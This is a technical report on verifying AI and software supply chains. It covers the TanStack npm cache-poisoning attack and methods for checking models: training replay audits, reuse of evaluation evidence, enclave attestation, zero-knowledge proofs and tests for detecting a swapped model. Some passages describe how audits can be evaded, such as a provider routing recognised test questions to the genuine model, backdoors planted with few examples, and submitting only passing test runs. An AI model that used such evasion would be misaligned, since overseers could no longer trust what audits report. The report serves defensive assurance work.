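TanStack is an open-source project that makes components for web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes a count of more than 12 million weekly downloads for one TanStack package. The project published to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, from an automated workflow on GitHub. The workflow proved its identity to npm with short-lived tokens like those Sigstore uses, so there was no stored password to steal.

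TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 an attacker from outside the project proposed a change to its code. An automated job that measured the software's size ran the proposed code without requiring approval. That job shared a cache with the release workflow, and at 11:29 UTC it saved the attacker's files there. Two minutes later the attacker removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, leaving nothing for reviewers to see.

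That evening a maintainer merged two legitimate changes from other people. Each merge started the release workflow, which restored the poisoned cache as designed, so the hostile code ran inside the real pipeline. The code read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages directly to npm between 19:20 and 19:26. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed.

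Installing one of these versions ran a program that stole passwords and access keys, then tried to infect other packages the victim maintained. The wider campaign reached more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI, and also hit the software company Grafana Labs. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that outside investigators found no evidence of tampering with the code the company delivers to users.

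The provenance on the malicious packages listed a GitHub-hosted machine as the builder, TanStack's repository as the source, and the release workflow on the main branch as the process. SLSA's analysis of the attack confirms that all three were accurate. A careful customer who checked the signature, the repository and the workflow would have found nothing wrong.

The customer would have been wrong to conclude that the packages contained only what the project's source code would produce, because the malicious files had come in through the cache. The provenance did not show that the cache was clean.

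### Were these level 3 builds?

Several reports said the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, a description Infosecurity Magazine attributes to the security company StepSecurity. SLSA says this is wrong because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, although the signatures were valid. The build broke three of the isolation rules for Level 3: one run poisoned another's cache, the poisoned cache influenced the second run's build environment, and the build steps could access the signing identity.

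StepSecurity's broader point is that provenance identifies the pipeline that produced a package, and a compromised pipeline can produce a malicious package with valid provenance. This is true at either level.

According to SLSA's analysis, a level 3 platform would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but TanStack's account supports the claim. The attack needed three weaknesses together (the job that ran outsiders' code, the shared cache and the readable token), so isolating the cache would have stopped it. The claim is also partly true by definition, because a platform that allows cache poisoning does not meet level 3. A buyer still has to find out whether a platform that advertises level 3 enforces the isolation, and SLSA allows operators to assess themselves.

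### What level 3 would still miss

Isolation protects a build from other builds, but not from hostile code that arrives by an approved route, such as a bad change that reviewers accepted or a compromised dependency. An isolated level 3 platform would run that code and accurately record that it had done so. According to SLSA, no policy applied to the resulting record can recover from this. Unsafe workflow settings, like the one that let an outsider's code run at TanStack, are also outside SLSA's scope.

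Reaching Level 3 can also change whom users have to trust. On GitHub, a project currently reaches it by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so its users then depend on whoever controls that workflow.

SLSA suggests several additional defences, some of which would have worked better against this attack than others. The malicious packages would probably have passed a check of source attestations, because the hostile code never entered the main branch and the two merged changes were legitimate. Source attestations protect instead against someone getting bad code approved.

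Independent rebuilding would have worked much better. A separate organisation takes the same source code, builds the package on its own machines and compares the result with the published file. Its machines would not have had TanStack's poisoned cache, so the two files would have differed. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs give the same bytes. The rebuilders must also be independent of each other, because an attacker who finds a flaw in software they all use can compromise them all. Rebuilding also cannot detect hostile code in the source, because every honest rebuilder will reproduce it.

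An alert would have been the easiest defence. Both workflow runs failed, yet new packages appeared while they were running, and SLSA estimates that monitoring for this combination would have caught the attack within minutes. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about 20 minutes later. But the alert would have worked only because the attacker was clumsy. TanStack says it was lucky that the tests failed, and that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

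TanStack has since removed the unsafe trigger, cleared its caches and tightened its publishing controls, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that the project also admitted it had been careless, since GitHub had warned about that trigger for years.

### Can anyone rebuild a model to check it?

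The same attack could work on a training pipeline. Training jobs often cache prepared data, and an intruder who altered that cache could change what the model learns even though the provenance still listed the correct code, platform and original dataset. For ordinary software, rebuilding is a practical way to catch this. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, were identical when rebuilt.

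Model training usually fails such a test even when everyone is honest. Computers round after almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts, and different processor models combine the parts in different orders. The resulting differences accumulate over a training run. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that an auditor who reruns the training and gets different weights therefore cannot tell whether anyone cheated.

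Some engineers think people exaggerate this problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which argues that careful control of random seeds and parallel processing removes most of it. One team reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. But exact reproduction generally requires the same type of hardware and the same software versions, and the cost of retraining a large language model is itself an obstacle.

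Quantized copies are the easiest case, since making one involves no training. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded quantized-model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found none that recorded enough to rebuild the file under their protocol. Of these, 148 lacked only a record of the software version and build environment, while the original weights and any calibration file were obtainable.

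They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. With only the published information, one file matched. After they supplied two missing settings, seven matched exactly on standard PC processors. The settings were the precision used for each part of the model and whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. So the obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping, which publishers could fix easily. Publishers would also have to release the calibration file, because recomputing it from the same text gave slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the copy.

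Fine-tuning, the bank's further training on its example answers, costs more to repeat, so an auditor might check only a sample. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for a client who pays an outside firm for fine-tuning. The firm commits to a hashed record of every training step and saves the full training state at intervals. The client chooses steps at random only after this, then reruns them from the nearest saved state and compares the results. In the paper's tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, 2,100 rerun steps matched the originals to the last bit.

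Sampling catches frequent cheating much better than rare cheating. If *k* of *N* steps would fail a check and the auditor picks *s* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

**1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and ten checks, the chance is 41% if ten steps are bad and 5% if only one is. To have a 95% chance of picking a single bad step, the auditor would have to check 190 of the 200. The real odds are somewhat better, because rerunning from a saved state also covers the steps in between. Even so, the method suits a client who suspects the firm of skipping work to save money more than one who fears a saboteur. A saboteur may need very little: a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, note.

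Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating checks on steps where the firm's own figures looked unusual. In two tests with altered learning rates (the setting for how far each step moves the weights), this cut audit time by 49% and 67%. When the firm had skipped steps instead, the figures showed almost no sign of it, and the audit took 38% longer than random sampling. The researchers also chose the number of checks knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor would not know.

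Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, went furthest by designing an entire training run so that others could check it. They wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every supported processor, which makes it somewhat slower, and used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They published the data, the code and a saved state for every hundred steps. Anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. Repeating the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so they plan to have many volunteers check different steps. Assurance about the whole run then depends on enough volunteers taking part.

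The bank could ask for exact reruns of its own fine-tuning, for which it holds the data and code. It probably cannot get them for the underlying language model, because the supplier would have to open its training data and code to outsiders, and the model is likely to be far larger than Gensyn's. Even a perfect match would not show whether the training data was good. Xia and colleagues say their audit does not detect harmful training data. If a contractor had filled the bank's example answers with bad advice, an exact rerun would produce a model that gives the same bad advice.

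## Does the evidence describe the version being released?

Even with a trustworthy record of where the adviser's model file came from, the bank has to decide which test results apply to it. Most teams don't rerun every test after every change. They attach earlier results to the new release wherever they believe nothing relevant has changed. If they are wrong, the results may be genuine but no longer describe the system being released.

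### Why teams reuse results

The main reason is cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that it cost about $40,000 to test nine models once on nine benchmarks for a public leaderboard of AI agents. Agents' scores vary from run to run, and eight runs would have cost about $320,000. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a coding benchmark with a leading model can cost from a few hundred dollars to more than $2,200. A team tuning an agent repeats the test after each change to the prompt, the surrounding software or the model.

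Much of this spending would be wasted. An engineer who corrects a typo in the adviser's user guide has no reason to repeat the attack test. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update requires re-examining only the parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Task definitions and scoring methods can often be reused, but claims about a model's answers need new evidence if the model has changed materially.

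AI companies judge for themselves whether tests of an earlier version apply to the one they release. OpenAI ran some of its tests of o1, a model from 2024, on a "near-final checkpoint", a saved state from late in training. *Scope of testing*, part of the model's safety report, explains that OpenAI considered the later changes small enough for the results to apply. Outside testers often work on early versions too. miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch.

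Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that its results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) noted final-round tests on the released version for only some of the eight companies it covered. Results from a near-final version may be a good guide to the final model, but the reader has to trust the company's view that the last changes didn't matter.

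### When an old result can stand in for a new one

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, replace this judgement with explicit conditions. In their scheme, an evidence record is valid for a release if it meets all six:

- The policy authorises the signer for this particular control.
- The control's definition is the same as when the control ran. The definition covers its inputs, its authorised signers and how long its results last.
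- The context is the same, including the intended use and the risk level.
- Every declared dependency, meaning an input that the control's definition lists as able to change its result, has the same hash in the release as in the record.
- The record has not expired.
- The control passed.

The gate lets a release through if the team built it under the current policy and every control required at its risk level has a valid record. The risk level also needs a signed record, so a team cannot avoid tests by calling a high-risk system low-risk.

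Suppose the adviser's attack test has three declared inputs: the model file, the document index and the set of attacks. If the bank changes only the logo on the chat page, all three hashes still match and the earlier pass still counts. If it rebuilds the index, the index's hash no longer matches and the gate requires a new test.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that, under certain assumptions, a gate like this reaches the same decision as running every control again. A control without a valid record has to run either way. If a control has a valid record, its declared inputs haven't changed. If no other input can affect the result, running the control again would give the same result, so skipping it doesn't change the decision.

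The proof fails if the declaration omits an input. That input can change while the record still meets all six conditions, and a new run might then fail.

The proof also assumes that the same inputs give the same result, or that the policy handles random variation the same way in both cases. This matters for language models because their answers to the same prompt can vary. Suppose the adviser resists 94% of attacks on average and the rule requires 95% on a test of 200 attacks. If the outcomes vary independently, the adviser has about a 34% chance of passing by luck. A team that runs the test three times has a 71% chance of getting at least one pass, and none of the six conditions stops the team from submitting only the passing result. The bank's policy would need its own rule for repeated tests, such as averaging all runs.

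### Three gates, nine manipulations

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a prototype with nine controls and tried three kinds of gate on it. Each works with a planner, software that selects which controls to run after a change. The planner-trusting gate releases a system if every control the planner scheduled has passed, much as an ordinary pipeline releases when all its jobs pass. The signature-only gate requires a signed, passing record for each mandatory control and checks that the release names the current policy. The full gate applies all the conditions above and ignores the planner's choices, so a faulty planner can cause unnecessary tests or delays but cannot get an untested system released.

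Each scenario began with a release that had complete, valid evidence. The researchers then changed something and introduced a fault or a deception.

| What went wrong | Planner-trusting | Signature-only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner skipped the fairness test after the data changed | released | released | stopped |
| Evidence came from a different deployment | released | released | stopped |
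| Someone changed a failed privacy result to a pass after signing | released | stopped | stopped |
| The model's own team signed its robustness result | released | released | stopped |
| Evidence had expired | stopped | released | stopped |
| Policy changed before release | released | stopped | stopped |
| Team declared too low a risk level | released | released | stopped |
| A mandatory test never ran | released | stopped | stopped |
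| An undeclared input to the fairness test changed | released | released | released |
| **Stopped, out of nine** | **1** | **3** | **8** |

The skipped fairness test went as follows:

1. The release has a genuine fairness pass for its dataset.
2. The team replaces the dataset. The fairness test declares the dataset as an input, so it should run again.
3. The planner wrongly leaves the test out, and the old pass stays among the evidence.
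4. The planner-trusting gate releases the system because everything on the planner's list passed. The signature-only gate releases it because the old pass has a valid signature.
5. The full gate compares the new dataset's hash with the one in the record. They differ, so it holds the release.

The undeclared input was the cohort definition, which sets out how the fairness test divides people into groups:

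1. The release again has a genuine fairness pass.
2. The test's definition does not list the cohort definition as an input.
3. The team changes the groups, for example by moving the boundary between two age bands.
4. All the declared hashes still match, so all three gates accept the old pass and release the system.

The system may treat the new groups unequally, but no one has tested it on them.

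The full gate's score of eight shows that the code works as designed. The score is not very surprising, since the researchers wrote both the gate and the scenarios, and most scenarios break one of the gate's own conditions. The prototype also assumes that authorised signers are honest and that nobody has stolen their keys. The simpler gates' failures are more informative because many real pipelines work in similar ways. A valid signature did not help when the record described another dataset or another deployment.

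### How often do declarations leave something out?

To find out, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for running AI pipelines. A DVC project divides its work into stages, such as preparing data, training and evaluation, and lists each stage's inputs in a file. According to DVC's documentation, the tool skips a stage if its command, dependencies and parameters have not changed, and programmers should write stages that read only from the files they declare.

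The researchers gathered 714 public pipelines and replayed 38,083 commits, which are saved changes to a project. These projects had no governance gate, so the researchers treated each stage as a control and its output as the evidence. For every commit, they used software to determine which stages DVC would have skipped. The software then separately traced the code each stage imports and the settings it refers to, ignoring edits to comments and formatting. If that code or those settings had changed and DVC would still have skipped the stage, the researchers counted a stale reuse.

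Under DVC's own rule, reuse let the pipelines skip 83.4% of stage runs. But 3.3% of all commits, and 8.9% of those that changed code, included at least one stale reuse. This affected 218 of the 714 pipelines (31%) at some point.

Of the results that DVC would have reused, those from evaluation stages were stale most often, at 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. This is worrying because a gate would rely on evaluation results. The comparison is somewhat rough because the study identified evaluation stages partly by words such as "test" or "score" in their names.

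Incomplete declarations were much more common than stale results. In the latest versions of the projects, 54% of the stages that ran Python code left at least one piece of the project's own code out of their declarations, and 6% did not list the script they ran. Most of these gaps usually do no harm because the missing file rarely changes on its own, which is probably also why people don't notice them.

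The researchers then compared DVC's rule with three stricter ones. The last column also counts changes to the project's list of outside software packages. Such a change could affect any stage, but reading the code does not show whether it did.

| Rule for deciding what to rerun | Stage runs avoided | Commits with stale reuse | Including package changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inputs only | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
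| Declared inputs and imported code | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Declared inputs, imported code and packages | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after a change to code or settings that no stage declares | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code automatically cuts stale reuse by almost nine-tenths and lowers the savings by less than two percentage points. However, the 0.4% rate is partly a result of how the study measured staleness. The researchers used the same kind of analysis to find imported code for both the rule and the standard they judged it against. Both would miss a file whose name the program works out while running, or data outside the project, so the true rates are probably higher.

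Public repositories are not a sample of industrial pipelines either. Many are course or personal projects, and a commit is not a release. A bank might declare its inputs more carefully than a student, or it might have a larger, messier pipeline with more inputs to overlook. Among the public projects with at least five stages, the rate of stale reuse was 4.8%.

### Did the changes affect the results?

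An undeclared change does not necessarily make the old result wrong. The researchers examined the code by hand for a random sample of 40 stale reuses. They confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36, and the other four were false positives. In 14 of the 36, the change plausibly altered the output. One project, for example, had rewritten the system prompt of the AI agents it was benchmarking, so the stored scores came from agents with different instructions. The other 22 changes were harmless, such as a new function that nothing used yet.

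Combining the audit with the replay, the researchers estimate that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that had plausibly changed. With a sample of only 40, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.7%.

Running the stages again would have given stronger evidence than reading the code, but the attempt mostly failed. The researchers picked 40 events that looked suitable. They tried to run each stage twice on the old version, to check that its output was stable, and once on the new version. All the runs finished with a stable result for only three events. The output stayed the same in two of them and changed in the third, where a project for predicting which customers would leave had added 13 features to a settings file that its data stage did not declare.

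Of the other 37, four gave different outputs on the two runs of the old version, and one ran on the old version but crashed on the new one. The rest failed for reasons such as missing files, missing packages and errors in the code. These failures are some evidence of poor record-keeping, since a fully declared stage should run from its declared inputs, but we can learn very little from them about how often a stale result is wrong.

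### Property valuations in Cook County

The clearest case is *model-res-avm* (2023), in which the Cook County Assessor's Office publishes the pipeline that produces initial valuations for over a million homes in and around Chicago. Property taxes depend on these valuations. The evaluation stage calculates how consistent the valuations are and whether the model treats cheap and expensive homes alike.

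Until August 2024, the pipeline's DVC file declared each stage's data and parameters but not the script that the stage ran. On 24 January 2024, a programmer corrected one line of the evaluation script, replacing a function that takes the smaller of two numbers with one that takes the larger. The line was supposed to raise zero or negative estimates to 1 before the script calculated the fairness statistics. The old version instead capped estimates at 1, so as written it would have changed a $300,000 estimate to $1.

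If someone had then run the pipeline to see the corrected statistics, with nothing else changed, DVC would have found the same data and parameters as before, skipped the evaluation and left the old statistics in place. A gate that checked the declared inputs would have accepted the result as valid.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024. That month the maintainers added the scripts to the declarations, and the replay found no stale reuse in the next 141 commits. This supports the study's method because the maintainers had independently found the same gap and closed it in the same way.

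The study infers what DVC would have done from the project's history. It does not show that the office published a wrong statistic. The office's two final models for 2024 ran in February and March, after the correction, and new valuations should have changed the evaluation stage's declared data and caused that stage to run again. Statistics based on $1 houses would also have been hard to miss, but a subtler error in the same place could have lasted much longer.

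### Rerunning a sample of the checks

A gate cannot detect an input that nobody declared, but a team can test whether its declarations are complete. It picks some of the controls it was going to skip, runs them anyway and compares the new results with the stored ones. If it reruns a random fraction *r* of the reused controls at each release, and the same fault is present in *n* releases, the chance of missing it every time is

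**(1 − r)^n**

If the bank reruns 10% of its reused controls at each of ten releases, the chance that it misses a fault present in all ten is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. To get that chance below 5%, it would need 29 releases at the same rate, or it could rerun about 26% of the controls at each of ten releases.

The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes the fault. In the audit, only 35% of the stale reuses involved a change that plausibly altered the output. If each rerun had only a 35% chance of giving a different result, the bank would miss the fault over ten releases about 70% of the time. When results vary by chance, the comparison is harder still, because a different score may not indicate a fault.

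The researchers also simulated this method on the 714 pipelines. Rerunning 10% of the reused stages and declaring each missing input once it was found reduced the number of commits with stale reuse by only 22%, even assuming that every stale input changes the output, because new files kept introducing new gaps. Treating the first discrepancy as a sign that the declarations were unreliable, and adding imported code automatically from then on, reduced the number by 55%. Adding imported code automatically from the start reduced it by 87%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect that declarations are incomplete, but a poor substitute for completing them.

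### Inputs outside the pipeline

Software can easily trace imported code because that code sits in the project. The bank's adviser may also depend on things outside the project. For example, if the bank reaches its language model over the internet, the bank has no model file to hash.

Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, point out that a provider can swap the model behind an unchanged name. They built a system that decides whether an AI bug-finding tool is still fit to influence a release, and gave it evidence from 80 runs of the tool, 40 on each of two OpenAI models. When they switched from one model to the other, the system withdrew the evidence for the old model and changed its verdict to "inconclusive", and the policy then determines whether to hold the release or allow a recorded exception. This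 is better than continuing to rely on the old pass, but the system can respond only to changes it can observe, so the old verdict might remain in place after a swap that the provider did not disclose.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which changes should require a new evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a safety certificate name the model version and safety settings it depends on, and state what kind of change would require re-evaluation. It also acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on which changes should.

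Expiry dates limit the damage from unnoticed changes. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes giving every piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of dependencies, although nobody has tested whether this leads to better decisions. If the bank's attack results expired after 30 days, it could rely on results for the old model for at most 30 days after a hidden swap. The next test would cover the new model, but the bank would not learn from a pass that the model had changed.

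## Can an outsider confirm which model was tested and which is in use?

The bank can at least hash its own model file. A customer or regulator usually has only a published score and a chat window, and the score may be for a different model than the one used in the chat.

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 models with a score from a different version than the one it released. Its announcement, which Willison (2025) quoted, credited Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", whose answers were longer than usual, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised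 this version to appeal to human voters.

The downloadable version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it below several older models, including GPT-4o, and quoted a user who had found it in 32nd place. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena did not forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". If LMArena had listed a hash of the tested weights beside the score, anyone could have hashed the download and seen that the two differed.

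Hashing doesn't help when the model runs on someone else's computer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. It found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints, each a named model sold by one of three resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% of a set of medical questions right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint match is only probabilistic, and these results don't show that official providers swap models.

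The served system can also change without any intent to deceive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the hidden instructions of the chatbot Grok. That year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model. Checking only the weights would probably have missed all these problems.

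### How a processor signs what it is running

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, encrypts and isolates a program's memory so that even the operating system and the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. When the program starts, the hardware takes a measurement, which is a hash of the program's code and configuration.

Remote attestation lets an outsider check that measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual exchange. The outsider sends a fresh random number. The processor signs the number and the measurement together, using a key that traces to the processor's manufacturer. The random number stops the machine's owner from replaying an old report.

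The measurement is only a hash, so the outsider also has to know which program it belongs to. Somebody has to publish source code that others can build into a program with the same hash. The program usually loads the model weights after it starts, so it has to hash them itself and have the processor sign that hash as well.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to connect a test result with the model that later answers users. The design assumes that the provider will not show the model's weights to the auditor and that the auditor will not show the test to the provider.

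1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
2. A server starts an enclave from a published software image. The enclave creates a pair of keys, and the hardware signs the public key together with the measurement.
3. The provider and the auditor each check the measurement against the image they expect. The provider then encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can open them, and the auditor does the same with the test.
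4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off compartment that stops malicious code in the test or the model from tampering with the rest. Only a single overall score comes out.
5. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
6. To serve the model, the provider starts another enclave, which fetches the statement from the log. It hashes the weights it receives and shuts down if they do not match.
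7. The user's software checks the second enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted question. The answer comes back with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

A user who gets a harmful answer could later show that last statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

The paper's pseudocode differs from its description at step 5, where the pseudocode signs the hashes of the model and the test but publishes the score separately. An implementation would have to include the score in the signed data, because otherwise somebody could attach a different score to a genuine signature.

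The design also has an optional first stage for models too large for the enclave, in which an enclave makes a quantized copy and signs a statement that the copy came from the original. The provider can then have the copy audited and serve the original. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because the signature shows only the copy's origin, and the prototype's results suggest that the two models may behave differently.

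### What attestation costs

Schnabl and colleagues built the prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processors and no graphics processor (GPU). The model was Llama-3.1-8B, with its 8 billion weights rounded to four bits each. They ran it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarization) and ToxicChat (testing for toxic replies).

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
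|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit copy | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four cores without an enclave, 4-bit copy | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without an enclave, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper states that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that is the ratio for the set-up without an enclave. The ratio with the enclave is about 48, based on the paper's own prices. Most of the extra cost comes from running the model without a GPU. The enclave made the model only about 10% slower, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour.

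Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own protected mode. Running MMLU on the full-precision version of the same Llama model took 7.9 minutes with signed measurements and 7.7 without. When the test data stayed on disk, it took 8.8 minutes with them and 7.8 without. Both runs in each comparison used the protected mode, so these figures don't show any slowdown from the mode itself.

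Attesting a single answer is relatively slow because the software has to hash the whole model first. Attestation raised the time for one answer from 15 seconds to 43, but the time for a session of 50 questions rose only from 227 seconds to 256. If a provider hashed the weights once and served many users, the added time per answer would be very small.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much the protected mode slows a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Serving a model with 229 billion weights was about 1.5% slower on four of the GPUs and about 3% slower on all eight. With badly configured software, the slowdown was 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they did not test whether the protection holds or measure how long attestation takes. The result still matters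 because, as recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described protected GPUs as suited to tasks that fit on a single GPU.

Cost is therefore no longer a convincing reason for providers to refuse. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered and found that none let customers verify through its model interface that a model was running in an enclave, and none signed its evaluation results. Ansari attributes both gaps to product decisions, since the technology exists and Google and Amazon already sell enclaves for other work.

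### Other ways to check

Attestation works only if the provider cooperates and the outsider trusts a chip maker. The alternatives avoid one of these requirements, but they establish less or cost more.

| Method | What a pass supports | Rough cost | Whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | This model got this score and gave this answer | A few per cent more computing on recent GPUs | The chip maker and whoever has physical access |
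| Zero-knowledge proof | A fixed, secret model got this score on these texts | About two minutes per short text for 13 billion weights | The proof software |
| Statistical test | Recent answers look like those of the claimed model | Under a dollar per check | Whoever runs the test |
| Proof of training | These data and steps produced these weights | A few per cent with attested hardware, prohibitive with zero-knowledge proofs | As for the method used |

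### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, which works much like a hash and binds the provider to specific weights without disclosing them. The proof then shows that a model with exactly those weights produced the result.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to testing. The auditor decides what to measure and which values are acceptable. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the provider has committed to the weights, so the provider cannot adjust the model to suit them. The provider runs the model on the texts and returns the score with a proof, which the auditor can check in under half a second.

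On one GPU, a proof covering a 512-token text took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. For the larger model, proving a test of 500 such texts would take about 18 hours, which is tolerable for an audit before a release. Committing to that model would take about another half an hour, but only once. These times are sums of separate measurements of the model's main operations, made on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof might take longer.

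The proof also applies to a version of the model with its weights converted to integers, which is close to the served model but may not be identical. The auditor reveals the test texts to the provider, so each audit needs new ones. Attestable Audits can reuse its test because the test never leaves the enclave unencrypted.

Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow to verify every answer in a live chat. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed 803 seconds for each pass through a model with 13 billion weights. If every token needed its own proof, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. *NanoZK* (2026) proposes proofs for audits, spot checks and a few high-stakes decisions, and leaves live conversation to other methods. A provider could pass a zero-knowledge audit and serve a different model the next day unless somebody kept asking for proofs on a sample of real answers.

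Some proofs are faster to produce but give less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the proving time for a model with 7 billion weights from 388 seconds to milliseconds. It does this by assuming that different models can be told apart by their internal values, whereas the slower method relies on cryptography.

### Testing from the outside

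Customers can study a provider's answers without its cooperation. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this for models whose weights are public. The auditor sends the provider 200 ordinary requests, then runs the claimed model locally to calculate how unlikely each answer would be if that model had generated it.

Honest providers differ in their settings, such as how much randomness they allow, which makes a whole batch of answers more or less surprising. The method first adjusts for this batch-wide shift. It then counts the answers still over three standard deviations more surprising than expected, and flags the provider if there are too many. The requests cost less than $0.16 in total.

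The test wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time across 26 real endpoints. It was also run on 16 combinations of claimed model, substitute and type of request, with the substitute, a cheaper model, answering 10% of the requests. It caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of these combinations. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, served from its developer's own platform, and the test never caught it, even with 400 requests.

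A single flag is weak evidence. If a customer checked every month and the false alarm rate was 6.9%, an honest provider would have about a 58% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in a year. The customer should repeat the test before accusing the provider.

A provider who expects an audit can also defeat many of these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognises familiar test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Subtle substitutions are hard to spot even without such tricks. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit copy, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

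None of this helps the bank if its supplier keeps the weights secret, because the bank has no reference copy to compare with. The bank can still find out whether the model has changed since it was tested. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. A model set to minimum randomness nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same word, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

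They tried this on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found suitable prompts for most of them. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only text. Some providers also reveal the probability of each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that these probabilities can be used to detect a single step of further training.

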